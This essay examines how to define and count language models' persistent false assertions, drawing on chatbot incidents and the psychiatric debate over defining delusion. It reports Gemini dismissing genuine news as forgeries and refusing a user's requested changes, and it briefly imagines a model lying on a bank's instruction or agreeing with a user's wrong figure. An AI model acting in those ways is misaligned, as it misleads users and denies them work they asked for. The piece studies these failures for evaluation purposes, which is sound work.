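# Measuring persistent false assertions by language models without a strict definition

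## Errors that a language model will not give up

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on language models, and they sometimes state something false. Often the chatbot backs down as soon as a user objects, but sometimes it repeats the claim just as confidently, and it may explain away whatever evidence the user brings. "Persistent false assertion" is a working name for a false assertion that a model makes confidently and maintains when it should drop it. The name doesn't specify how confident the model must be or what sort of objection the claim must survive. Anyone who wants to count these errors or compare models immediately faces this problem. Psychiatrists have long had a version of the same problem with delusion.

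### Three e's in "seventeen"

On 13 September 2026, a content creator who goes by Husk posted a recording in which he asks ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". ChatGPT answered three instead of four. As *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) describes, it then offered to go through the word, spelled it aloud correctly, and concluded, "Those are three e's." It gave the same number when Husk objected, and when he told it the right answer, it said, "It's still three." After he pointed out for about the fifth time that it had just spelled out four e's, it said "Alright" and fell silent, which sounded like a concession. But when Husk asked whether it agreed, it said that it did not and that the number was still three.

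ChatGPT had also told Husk that its underlying model, GPT-6, was "pretty much" the smartest one around. An OpenAI employee replied to the post that the speech came from an older voice model, GPT-Live-1. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the voice model listens and speaks at the same time, and it can delegate a question that needs web search or deeper reasoning to a stronger model in the background. The employee said that it did not delegate in the recording. Husk asked why a user's repeated objections would not trigger delegation, and the employee called this a "good point".

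So the recording documents an error by the voice model, and GPT-6 probably never received the question. The remark about GPT-6 is harder to score than the letter count because OpenAI had promised to keep updating the background model. GPT-6 may well have been that model, even though it was not answering. Nobody in the recording challenged the remark, so we can't tell whether the chatbot would have maintained it.

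### The year that Gemini 3 would not accept

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, a day before its release. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a long review of the model, quotes his account. When Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025, it "kept inventing reasons" why he must be tricking it or playing an elaborate joke. He gave it news articles and images, and it replied that he had faked them all with generative AI. It argued that real Wikipedia entries were machine-made and listed the "dead giveaways". When he supplied results from Google Image Search, it cited tiny details in the thumbnails as signs of forgery.

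Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the model's Google Search tool. With the tool on, the model looked up the news and reversed itself. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, it wrote, "My internal clock was wrong." It confirmed headlines that Karpathy had already shown it, including the delay of the video game Grand Theft Auto VI, and apologised for "gaslighting" him.

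Some of the decisive evidence was therefore the same before and after, but a user had pasted it the first time and a search tool had fetched it the second. The comparison is imperfect because turning on a tool can also change the instructions that the product places ahead of a conversation. Karpathy guessed that he had an early version with outdated instructions of this kind.

A milder form of the problem persisted after the release. On 12 February 2026 the blogger jefftk (2026), in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, put four ordinary queries to Gemini 3.0 Pro and read the "thinking", text that the model generates before its answer and that is hidden unless the user opens it. Gemini correctly named the head of the US Department of War, but its thinking described the news reports behind that answer as "throwing up red flags" because they were dated 2026, and attributed them to an alternate reality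 or satire. For a query about the leading language models, the thinking listed current names correctly but labelled them "fictional projections". For a query about the vice president hosting a talk show, it described the search results as "almost certainly simulated" and treated the date in the prompt as a further sign of a test. The answers shown to the user were nearly always reasonable, in jefftk's judgement.

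### What the model has to go on

The way these systems generate text explains part of this. A model computes a probability for each possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, about four characters long on average. In an example from Google's *Prompt design strategies*, the model is given the words "The dog jumped over the" and assigns 0.77 to "fence", 0.12 to "ledge", 0.03 to "blanket" and smaller probabilities to other tokens. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This process is called next-token prediction, and the picking step is called sampling. A setting called the temperature controls how random the pick is. At zero the program always takes the most probable token, while at higher settings it sometimes takes less probable ones. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro* lists a default of 1.0, so the same question can get different answers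 even though the model has not changed.

The probabilities depend on the weights and the context. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts and that stay fixed during a conversation. The context is everything the model receives as input at a given moment: the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies, anything a search tool has fetched, and the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions.

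In pre-training, a language model learns to predict a huge body of text and other material. Fine-tuning then adjusts its weights on more selective data so that it follows instructions and behaves like an assistant. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the fine-tuning data for Gemini 3 Pro included instructions, records of human preferences and data for reinforcement learning, a method that rewards outputs for scoring well. The card lists January 2025 as the model's training cutoff, the point after which its training data include no new information.

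Google released the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and scheduled its withdrawal for 26 March 2026, so every public conversation with it took place more than nine months after its training cutoff. A model without a search tool cannot check a screenshot, and people do give chatbots invented news, so some doubt about any single article was reasonable. But people always use a model after its training data end, often long after, and a sensible guess at the year would have allowed for that even without a screenshot.

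A model's weights and its context can also conflict. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns developers that if a prompt contradicts real-world facts (the example is a prompt in which crabs are fictional), the model "may revert to its training data". The warning is about invented premises, but a true report of an event after the training cutoff conflicts with the training data in much the same way, so the same tendency could lead a model to reject real news. This is a plausible explanation of Karpathy's exchange, though nobody has tested whether it applies there.

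A common explanation for letter-counting errors is that a text model receives tokens rather than individual letters. Something similar may have caused ChatGPT's first wrong answer, although GPT-Live-1 takes in sound, and its units may not resemble those of a text model. This explains the later answers poorly, because by then the context contained the correct spelling and several statements by the chatbot that there were three e's.

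Researchers usually call such errors hallucinations, a term that covers any plausible but false or unsupported output, whether or not the model persists in it. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a thread on Google's developer forum, describes a Gemini coding tool that offered to add reference links to a user's website. Every link was dead. The links were hallucinations, but the user reports no argument with the tool over them, and an error can't be shown to persist unless it is challenged.

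An assertion is an output that presents a claim as true, outside fiction, role-play or supposition. People usually believe what they assert, but it is unsafe to infer the same of a language model, and philosophers dispute whether such systems have beliefs at all. Jefftk's last query, about the most surprising events of 2026 so far, shows how much assertion and belief might differ. In its thinking, Gemini settled on the assumption that the user wanted a forecast "framed as 'current news'" and planned its answer accordingly. An answer that followed this plan would assert that certain events had happened, although the thinking treated them as predictions.

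### Persistence across turns, conversations and wordings

A false assertion can persist across the turns of one conversation, across fresh conversations, or across different wordings of a question. These kinds of persistence need separate tests because they can have different causes.

Within a single conversation, a model's weights stay the same while its context grows to include its own earlier assertions. If one speaker in a dialogue has answered "three" four times, that speaker's fifth answer is likely to be "three" as well. Much of the persistence across turns may therefore come from the conversation itself. Husk's recording shows persistence across turns, as does Karpathy's exchange until he turned on search. Google DeepMind also list "possible degradation in multi-turn conversations" among the main risks of Gemini 3 Pro, without describing its form.

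A fresh conversation removes all that. If the same false claim returns, the cause is probably in the weights or in something else the conversations share, such as the system prompt. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker* reports that Husk asked GPT-Live-1 the same question about "seventeen" in July 2026, the day after OpenAI introduced the model, and that it answered "two". A model with the same name thus gave two different wrong answers to the same question. The difficulty with counting letters recurred, but the claim that there are *three* e's appears only in the September recording.

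The evidence of persistence across conversations is much stronger for Gemini's error about the current year. Early in 2026, raoul described in *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future :-)* showing the model a picture of a log with a 2026 date. The model treated the date as a bug, tried to fix it, and would not make the changes raoul wanted. A reply there recommends stating the current date in the prompt. Jefftk's example suggests that this can backfire, because the model in that case took the stated date as evidence that the scenario was staged.

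The previous generation of the model had the same fault. In another forum thread, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, users describe the error in AI Studio, Google's workbench for developers, though one of them got the correct date from the ordinary Gemini web app. Another user played along and persuaded the model that it was receiving information from someone in 2025. The model accepted this evidence but still maintained that its own present was April 2024.

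Reports like these establish that an error recurs, but they cannot show how often. Suppose a model gives a particular false answer with probability *p* in each fresh conversation. The chance that *n* independent conversations all produce it is *p*ⁿ. For ten conversations, that is about 0.35 if *p* is 0.9 and about 0.001 if *p* is 0.5, so ten attempts would help distinguish between these two cases. A single viral recording is very weak evidence of the rate, especially because people tend to post the conversations in which the chatbot fails.

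Rewording a question tests whether the model repeats a claim across different phrasings or only gives the same answer to one string of words. Google tells developers that a change of phrasing "often yields different responses" even when the meaning is the same. None of the cases above tests this properly. There is no record of anyone asking GPT-Live-1, in a new conversation, whether "seventeen" has more e's than "eleven", which has three. Jefftk's queries come closest, but they are four different questions. They show one premise, that the present is around 2024, recurring in answers about unrelated subjects.

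All these tests also require deciding which system is being tested. GPT-Live-1 did not change its answer without help from a stronger model, but ChatGPT might have if it could hand the question over to one. Gemini 3 kept giving the wrong year without search and stopped when it had search, presumably with the same weights.

### How many cases are there?

Four features seem to matter in these cases: the claim is false, the model states it confidently, the model maintains it despite objections (resistance to correction), and the claim influences the model's other answers or biases its later reasoning in the claim's favour (entrenchment). Each is a criterion, meaning that it counts towards something being a case of persistent false assertion but isn't required. The cases have these features in different combinations.

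| Case | False claim put to the user | Confident wording | Kept after objections | Effect on other answers or evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Seventeen", September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, to the end of the recording | Slight: the spelling stayed correct |
| Karpathy's exchange, November 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, until he turned on search | Strong: real articles became forgeries |
| jefftk's queries, February 2026 | Rarely | Mixed, and in the thinking | No user objected | Strong in the thinking, slight in the answers |
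| raoul's log, early 2026 | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Strong: a correct date became a bug |

Three of the four cases count if the model must make a false claim to the user and maintain it despite the user's objections. If the claim must also distort how the model handles other material, "seventeen" no longer counts. A stricter criterion might be that no evidence can dislodge the claim. This would exclude Karpathy's exchange, the most elaborate of the four, because he eventually found something that dislodged it. It would include "seventeen", but perhaps only because the voice model never passed the question on.

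Jefftk's queries qualify only if a model can make assertions in its thinking, and if contrary search results count as correction even when no user objects. Sorting the cases by confidence would group them differently again. The table records only how sure the wording sounded, and none of these users measured how strongly the model favored its answer, for instance by asking the same question many times and counting how often each answer came up.

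## Why a strict definition fails

A strict definition lists conditions that every case meets and nothing else does. For these errors, the obvious candidate is "a false assertion, made with high confidence, that survives correction". Psychiatrists have used a very similar definition of delusion for more than a century and have seen many patients whose delusions do not fit it.

### Three marks of a delusion

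In 1913 the German psychiatrist Karl Jaspers described three marks of a delusion. The patient feels certain of it, other people cannot correct it, and its content is wrong or impossible. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes these as pragmatic criteria, guides for clinicians and researchers that need not all be present in every case. Jaspers himself thought it "superficial and wrong" to reduce delusions to false beliefs that nobody can correct. *Understanding delusions* (Kiran and Chaudhury, 2009) describes how he distinguished several forms of belief and, on one reading, set the "primary" delusion apart because other people cannot understand it. None of the three marks captures that difference. The marks still passed into the textbooks, and *On defining delusions* (Spitzer, 1990) traced the official American definition of the time back to them.

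That definition comes from the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook of diagnoses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) quotes the version in the glossary of the fourth edition, DSM-IV. It defines a delusion as a false belief, based on an incorrect inference about external reality, that a person holds firmly even though almost everyone else disagrees and despite "incontrovertible and obvious proof or evidence to the contrary". The definition excludes beliefs that are ordinary in the person's culture or subculture, such as articles of religious faith. A value judgement counts as a delusion only if it is extreme enough to defy credibility.

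The fifth edition, DSM-5, kept this glossary entry word for word in 2013. But its discussion of schizophrenia describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", which doesn't require them to be false. A true belief can therefore be a delusion under this description but not under the glossary entry.

### Patients who do not fit

In 2007 the cognitive scientist Max Coltheart raised five questions about the glossary definition. Couldn't a true belief be a delusion if the person had no good reason for it? Might some delusions be imaginings that the person mistakes for beliefs? Must every delusion come from an inference? Some people with schizophrenia say they have no bodily organs, which is hardly a claim about external reality. Does that mean it isn't a delusion? And couldn't a belief be delusional even if a whole community held it?

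Real patients have raised the question of whether a delusion must be false. Parsapoor and Sayyah (2026), in *When Delusion Becomes Reality*, report on a 42-year-old woman whom several psychiatrists treated over six years for delusional jealousy. Three antipsychotic drugs made no difference. After her first session of electroconvulsive therapy, her husband confessed to a relationship of more than five years and a secret second marriage. Parsapoor and Sayyah still find features of delusion in her case, because she read so much into small clues such as unexplained expenses. That is debatable, since the clues may have been decent evidence, in which case her doctors misdiagnosed her. Rodrigues and Banzato (2010), in *Construct representation and definitions in psychopathology*, imagine a clearer case, in which someone finds proof of secret surveillance in every trivial event of the day and, by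 coincidence, really is under investigation. This person's reasoning is disordered even though the belief is true.

The criteria of conviction and incorrigibility also have exceptions. Rodrigues and Banzato describe a patient who believed that he had a key role in a galactic war but was never absolutely sure of it. Another patient had a persecutory delusion that she was being filmed, which persisted through two years of medication. After her family repeatedly tried to prove it false, she finally agreed that nobody was filming her, although she still felt as if someone was.

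These patients show that the conditions are not necessary. In *Delusion and Natural Kinds*, Samuels uses an imaginary philosopher, Professor Smith, to show that they are not sufficient either. Smith's career depends on a pet theory that is false, that Smith reached by faulty reasoning, and that nobody else accepts. Strong arguments against the theory have not weakened Smith's commitment to it. Smith meets all five conditions of what Samuels calls the Standard Account (falsity, conviction, isolation from what others believe, resistance to argument and resistance to contrary information), but no psychiatrist would diagnose psychosis on those grounds.

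Spitzer proposed a new definition based on Jaspers's certainty and incorrigibility, which concerns how a person states something, regardless of whether it is true. This definition handles the case of the man under investigation, but it still excludes the half-convinced galactic warrior and seems to include Professor Smith. James Gilleen and Anthony David concluded in 2005 that a more precise definition was probably impossible. They observed that in everyday practice, psychiatrists regard some patients as deluded even though their beliefs, taken in isolation, would not meet the standard criteria. They compared a delusion to a syndrome, a group of features that tend to occur together, rather than to a single symptom. They wanted to keep the concept, since patients who meet every usual criterion are easy to find.

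Others have replaced the yes-or-no conditions with dimensions that vary by degree. Appelbaum and colleagues (1999), in *Dimensional Approach to Delusions*, credit the idea to John Strauss, who proposed in 1969 to rate delusions by conviction, preoccupation, implausibility and how far they depend on outside influences. Several researchers developed the idea further, including Thomas Oltmanns in 1988. Daniel Freeman's 2008 list includes preoccupation, distress and interference with social life, which earlier definitions left out. On this approach, the galactic warrior scores low on conviction and high on other dimensions.

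### The same test for language models

Some researchers have proposed strict definitions for language models. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the psychiatric term for "high-belief hallucinations", which are false answers with an estimated belief score above a chosen threshold. This definition covers only falsity and confidence. The paper presents persistence despite counterevidence as an observed property of these errors.

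*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for a strict definition. Kim and colleagues want "hallucination" to mean a confident incorrect response, with "confident" meaning that the response does not explicitly express uncertainty. They argue that confident errors are more dangerous because they give the reader no cue to check them. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work.

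They then divide hallucinations into two kinds by asking the question again with different wording, instructions or sampling settings, but no added hints. An error is a "semantic illusion" if any version produces the right answer, and a "confabulation" if every version produces a confident wrong answer. The division is useful in practice. When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods on two models, methods for fixing errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations.

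A stipulated definition can therefore be useful. Rodrigues and Banzato point out that definitions are used both to identify the members of a class and to describe what the class is like, and that a definition can be good for one purpose and bad for the other. A blood glucose threshold identifies people with diabetes but doesn't describe much of the disease. A strict definition of persistent false assertion might likewise work for selecting cases for an experiment. But if someone takes it to cover all and only the errors that matter, each of its clauses fails.

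One problem is the requirement that the assertion be false. Suppose that a model without a search tool rejects every recent news article as fake and cites tiny details in the pictures as proof, much as Gemini 3 did with Andrej Karpathy. Then a user pastes in an article that really is fake, and the model rejects it on the same worthless grounds. This assertion is true, so the definition excludes it, although it seems to belong with the others because the same fault produced it. The real error may be a false premise about what year it is, but the definition applies to assertions, and the model may never state that premise.

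Whether an assertion is false also depends on what it is compared with. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Feng, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is correct about the actual world but wrong about the world of the passage. Feng proposes to treat all hallucination as inaccurate modelling of some world, which shows up in the model's output. The scorer then has to decide which world the answer is about.

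A strict definition might require the model to be confident. Suppose a model begins each reply with "I could be mistaken" but still gives the wrong year after ten objections, and meanwhile treats every 2026 date in a user's files as a bug. The hedge makes very little difference to the user, who still cannot get the files handled correctly. Under the scheme of Kim and colleagues, a question the model never answers correctly does not count as a hallucination if the model admits doubt under even one test condition. A model could give a confident wrong answer to 29 rewordings and a doubtful wrong answer to the thirtieth, and the question would count as expressed uncertainty.

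Requiring a false claim to survive correction would exclude Karpathy's own example, because Gemini 3 stopped making the claim once it had a search tool. If surviving correction means surviving everything that anyone tries, whether a claim qualifies also depends on how long people keep trying. Kim and colleagues note that their labels similarly depend on the number of rewordings tried, since more rewordings can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse. In their experiments, 18% to 24% of labels changed this way, but labels from about ten rewordings agreed well with those from all 30.

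An ordinary error can meet all three conditions. Suppose every reference work gives 1741 as the birth year of a minor composer, but the undigitised parish register gives 1740. A model answers 1741 with high confidence. A user who has seen the register objects three times but offers only her word, and the model keeps its answer. The assertion is false, confident and uncorrected, yet a good reference librarian would have done the same. Like Professor Smith, the model fits the definition without having the fault that the definition was meant to detect.

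The natural repair is to count only corrections that come with sufficient evidence. I think most people would agree with the idea, but it replaces a clear condition with a matter of degree, because someone has to decide what is sufficient. A pasted article is weaker evidence than the same article fetched from the newspaper's website, because a user can invent the pasted one, and a dozen pasted articles are stronger evidence than one. The DSM's standard of "incontrovertible" proof has a similar problem, since the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that some delusions are impossible to disprove in practice.

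### Concepts with no required feature

Philosophers have long doubted that every useful concept has a strict definition. *Family resemblance and semantics* (2015) quotes the best-known example, Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of games in the *Philosophical Investigations*. Board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic Games have no single feature in common. Wittgenstein instead found "a complicated network of similarities overlapping and criss-crossing", which he compared to the resemblances in a family, where some members share a build and others a gait or eye colour. People learn to use the word "game" correctly without a list of conditions.

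Biologists and anthropologists turned a similar idea into a method of classification. In *Circumstantial Deliveries*, Needham (1982) contrasts monothetic classes, whose members all share at least one defining feature, with polythetic classes, whose members each have most of the features on a list. Photons form a monothetic class, and what is true of one photon is true of any other. He argues that social institutions such as marriage usually do not form monothetic classes. Two societies may both have marriage but differ in any particular feature of it.

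The philosopher of biology Morton Beckner had stated the conditions more exactly in 1959, in a passage that Hjørland reproduces in *Monothetic / polythetic classification* (2006). Given a group of individuals and a set *G* of properties, each individual has a large but unspecified number of the properties in *G*, each property in *G* belongs to a large number of the individuals, and no property in *G* belongs to all of them. A class that meets all three conditions is "fully polythetic", a term that Open Measure's *Fully Polythetic Class (Dictionary Entry)* quotes from Kenneth Bailey. If one of the properties belongs to every member, the class can still be polythetic, but not fully polythetic.

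The counterexamples above fit this pattern once entrenchment joins the list.

| Case | False | Confident | Survives correction | Shapes other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real fake, rejected on worthless grounds | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong year, always with a hedge | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Karpathy's exchange | Yes | Yes | No, once search was on | Yes |
| Three e's in "seventeen" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly |

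Each of the four cases meets three of the four criteria and misses a different one, so no criterion is common to all four. Four yes-or-no criteria have sixteen possible combinations, and a rule of "at least three" admits five of them. If it seems odd to call a true statement a persistent *false* assertion, falsity can be made compulsory, along with at least two of the other three criteria. That rule admits four combinations and gives a class that is polythetic but not fully so. It is the better rule for counting errors, but there is more reason to keep the true case when looking for the fault behind them.

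### Whether the features need a common cause

Neither Wittgenstein's account nor Beckner's explains why the features occur together. The philosopher Richard Boyd added an explanation with his "homeostatic property clusters". As Samuels describes the view, a kind of this sort has properties that tend to occur together because of some causal mechanism, although no member needs all of them. The mechanism, rather than the cluster, defines the kind, if anything does. Samuels gives the example of influenza, in which coughing and a raised temperature often occur together because a virus causes both. Someone who has the virus but no cough still has influenza. *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (de Canson, 2026) applies the same account to diseases in general, with the underlying disease process as the mechanism.

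This is a much stronger claim than family resemblance, and Boyd and Ian Hacking discussed the difference in 1991. Boyd (1991) quotes Hacking's view that what puts things into a family "is not nature but people in concert". In Boyd's clusters, nature at least partly determines which things belong together. Hacking (1991), in *On Boyd*, granted that this solves a problem for accounts based on resemblance alone. Any two things in a jumble may resemble each other in some way, but a common mechanism gives a reason to treat some collections as more than a jumble.

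A common cause also helps developers predict the effects of a treatment. If one mechanism made a language model confident in a false claim, kept it repeating the claim despite objections and spread the claim to other answers, removing that mechanism should weaken all three behaviors. If each behavior had a separate mechanism, a developer might make the wording less confident without changing the other two.

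Nobody has found such a mechanism for delusion. Samuels sees some grounds for optimism, because delusions very often have all five features of the Standard Account and because studies link delusions to a habit of jumping to conclusions. The second ground has become weaker. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a 2023 study found that the link with delusion-like beliefs shrank severely or disappeared after the researchers removed careless participants from the data. *Delusion as a Folk Psychological Kind* argues that delusion in general is unlikely to be a natural kind, but that some of its subtypes may have causes of their own.

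Something similar is probably true of language models. A model may repeat "three" because the conversation already contains that answer several times, and it may give the wrong year because its training data ended long before. These causes call for different remedies. Kim and colleagues found that fixes work better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, which is consistent with this, although they reworded questions rather than arguing with the model.

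Boyd's view has weaker versions. Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, argues that mechanisms are neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the stability they were supposed to provide is what matters. If a cluster holds together reliably, researchers can make predictions from it before they know why it does. Craver, in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, adds that convention plays a part even where mechanisms exist, because people partly decide which mechanisms define a kind and when two mechanisms count as the same. When measuring persistent false assertions, it is sensible to look for stability first, because it is easier to test than a common cause and a common cause would have little to explain without it.

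### Is a cluster only a vague definition?

A critic may object that "enough of these features" is just a strict definition with the hard part left out. According to Hjørland's summary, the psychologist J. P. Sutcliffe went further and argued that the idea of a polythetic class is incoherent, because words such as "class" and "membership" lose their meaning if the members have no property in common.

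One answer to Sutcliffe's objection is that all cases that meet an "at least three of four" rule share the property of meeting it. But a rule with a fixed number is itself a necessary and sufficient condition, only more complicated than the simple list. The vagueness lies in Beckner's "large (but unspecified) number". Researchers have to choose a specific number, and different choices will give different totals. A researcher who reports that a model makes 40 persistent false assertions per thousand questions should therefore also report the count under a slightly looser and a slightly tighter rule.

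The complaint about vagueness is fair when people only talk about a cluster concept. It is much weaker once somebody scores the criteria separately, because the scores can show that the cluster was a mistake. Confidence, resistance and entrenchment might turn out to be unrelated, so that a confident false claim was no harder to correct than a hesitant one. The name would then cover three different problems, and developers would do better to track each separately. The criteria might also correlate so closely that one could stand in for the rest. Delusion falls between these extremes. Appelbaum and colleagues rated 328 patients on six dimensions and found mostly modest correlations. Scores can also fail in a more basic way, if two people who apply the same criteria to the same transcript disagree.

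There may also be no natural boundary between delusions and ordinary odd beliefs. Some psychiatrists hold that the two lie on a continuum, and Samuels cites a review in which more than 8% of the general population reported psychotic experiences. A continuum would count against the idea that delusion is a distinct kind. It would be less of a problem for a set of scores, which can describe a case near the middle without forcing it into either category.

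### Where the psychiatric analogy stops

Some distinctions from psychiatry carry over to language models quite well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates circumscribed delusions, which have little effect on a person's other thoughts and behaviour, from elaborated ones, which do. A man with a circumscribed delusion may say that an impostor has replaced his wife but never look for her. ChatGPT's miscount of the letters in "seventeen" was circumscribed, since it didn't affect how ChatGPT spelled the word, while Gemini 3's error about the year was elaborated.

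Two other features of delusion that matter a great deal in the clinic, distress and impaired functioning, have no counterpart in these cases. Impaired functioning means trouble with work, friendships or looking after oneself, and a language model has no job, friends or personal needs in that sense. When Gemini refused, because of a 2026 date, to make the changes raoul wanted, raoul was the one who suffered. One can measure how much a false claim damages a model's performance on other tasks, but that measures entrenchment or harm to users rather than impairment in the clinical sense.

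How much the analogy loses here depends on how far the concept of delusion involves impaired functioning. *Cultural Invariance and the Diagnosis of Delusions* compares two students with superstitions about exams. One thinks he needs a lucky rabbit's foot, which he owns. The other thinks she needs to see nine parked red cars, and she spends hours before each exam looking for them. Both ignore the evidence that their marks depend on how much they study. The paper treats both beliefs as delusional and regards the second student's troubles as a reason for treatment, not as part of what a delusion is. The analogy loses little on that view, but it loses a good deal on Freeman's account, which puts distress and interference with life among the main characteristics of delusion.

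The DSM's exemption for culturally accepted beliefs is even harder to apply to language models. It is vague even for people, because nobody can say how many believers make a subculture, and psychiatrists recognise *folie à deux*, in which two people share one delusion. A language model has no culture of its own, but it learned from text by people of many cultures, and millions of people may agree with it when it repeats a popular misconception. Exempting such claims would excuse some of the errors that users most need to know about. Agreement among models is no better as a test, because copies of one model share the same weights and different models often learn from much the same text. A thousand matching answers may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

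Counterexamples to the DSM definition are convincing because clinicians already agree, at least roughly, on whom they regard as deluded. Rodrigues and Banzato suggest that clinicians rely on the whole encounter, including the patient's emotional reactions and apparent detachment from common sense, and often cannot explain how they recognised a case. No profession has comparable experience with false claims by chatbots. The judgement that a hedged wrong year "seems to belong", or that the composer's birth year does not, is intuitive, and other readers may classify the same cases differently.

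## Telling false assertion from lying, pretending and guessing

A transcript may not show a persistent false assertion even if a chatbot states the same falsehood five times. The scorer needs a reference to establish that the statement is false and grounds for thinking that the model was asserting it, because a model can also write false sentences when it plays a character, follows an instruction to mislead, or accepts a mistake in the user's question.

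### Who supplies the right answer

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini about fake content and false claims circulating online. It compared their answers with its own fact checkers' findings and counted 39 major errors. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash all described a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro described footage of a real market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

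Many of these questions have a definite answer that a fact checker can find, such as when and where someone filmed a video. Grok claimed that the party Reform UK had not said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales, and one quotation from the party is enough to refute that. A few questions are harder to check. Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed that the King had intervened in London's affairs on some occasions. To call this false, a fact checker has to look for such occasions and find none, so the verdict depends on how thorough the search was.

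Full Fact also listed six errors it found after it had written about the claims, five of which continued earlier errors. ChatGPT and three versions of Gemini had misdated a video of a September 2025 march to May 2026, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro was still listed for that error afterwards. Only Grok was still listed for the human chain. A published fact check acts as a weak correction, because a chatbot with web search can find it even if no user objects. Some of the improvement may be chance. A chatbot that gets the answer right may also be repeating Full Fact's article, in which case it would probably fail on the next fake.

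### Claims that used to be true

The sixth error was Grok's statement that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York, which had been true until the start of 2026. Facts that change after a model's training cutoff complicate any test. In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union ran a large study of how chatbots handle news. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini wrongly named Francis as the current Pope. Status-Q's *Fake (AI) News* says that someone asked the question shortly after Pope Leo's election, and that Copilot's answer also mentioned that Francis was dead.

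A statement about the present should count as false if it is false when the user reads it. The user wants to know who is Pope now, and the training cutoff explains a wrong answer but does not make it true. An answer that begins "as of my last update" makes a different claim, which may well be true. Recording whether the statement was true at the cutoff is still useful, because stale knowledge and invention need different remedies. The cutoff is not always the cause, since Copilot's reply already contained the newer information. In the same study, a chatbot took stale information from a source it cited, a BBC article almost 20 years old, and said that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

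In Full Fact's project *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers and data scientists put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They score timeliness separately from factuality, and timeliness includes whether the model recognises that its knowledge may be out of date. For the first report, they annotated answers to 22 questions by hand and compared them with benchmark answers. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current. Several also gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied to all four nations, so a reference answer needs a place as well as a date. The reference answer may also need updating during a test that runs for weeks. Otherwise, a model that keeps giving last month's correct answer will still be marked correct after that answer has become wrong.

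### Contested claims and invented evidence

Formal definitions of hallucination usually assume that every question has one right answer. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives a definition in which a function *f* assigns the sole correct output *f(s)* to each input *s*, and a model *h* hallucinates if *h(s)* ≠ *f(s)* for at least one input, however much training it has had. It supports a proof that every computable model hallucinates relative to some *f*. The definition suits arithmetic, but nobody can specify *f(s)* for a question such as whether voters should have to show identification.

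Some benchmarks choose an authority instead. The Open Data Institute checks models' answers about British public services against the government's website, gov.uk. This is sensible for a question about capital gains tax, where the government sets the rules. But a statement that gov.uk does not support may still be true, and an official page can be out of date. For persistent false assertion, the safest course is to add a third label, "undetermined", and count only statements that the reference contradicts. Contested topics often include statements that a reference can contradict, such as a claim about which documents an identification rule accepts, even when people disagree about whether the rule is fair.

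A chatbot can also make a true claim and invent the evidence for it. In the BBC study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated chatbot answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that, of more than 3,000 answers, 31% had a significant sourcing problem, 20% had a factual inaccuracy and 45% had at least one significant issue. Sourcing problems included links that did not match the sources the chatbot named.

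When an answer mixes true and false assertions, evaluators should assess each one separately. Suppose a model says that a drug lowers blood pressure and that a trial in Leeds proved it. If the drug works but the trial never took place, only the second assertion is false. If a user objects that there was no such trial and the model insists there was, that counts as a persistent false assertion, even though the model is right about the drug.

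### One false figure, several explanations

Once the scorer knows the statement is false, they have to ask why the model produced it. The consumer organisation Which? asked several chatbots, "How should I invest my £25k annual Isa allowance?" The allowance for these tax-free savings accounts was £20,000 at the time. Gemini, Meta's chatbot and Perplexity corrected the figure. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and advised on investing £25,000, which could have led a user to break the tax rules.

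The model may have given a wrong allowance because it was agreeing with the user. The table lists the other possible explanations, with invented examples and a test for each.

| Explanation | How a model might come to give £25,000 | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | A bank has instructed it to bring in deposits | Ask without the instruction: it says £20,000 |
| Role-play or supposition | It is writing lines for a bad adviser in a novel | Ask outside the story whether the figure is right |
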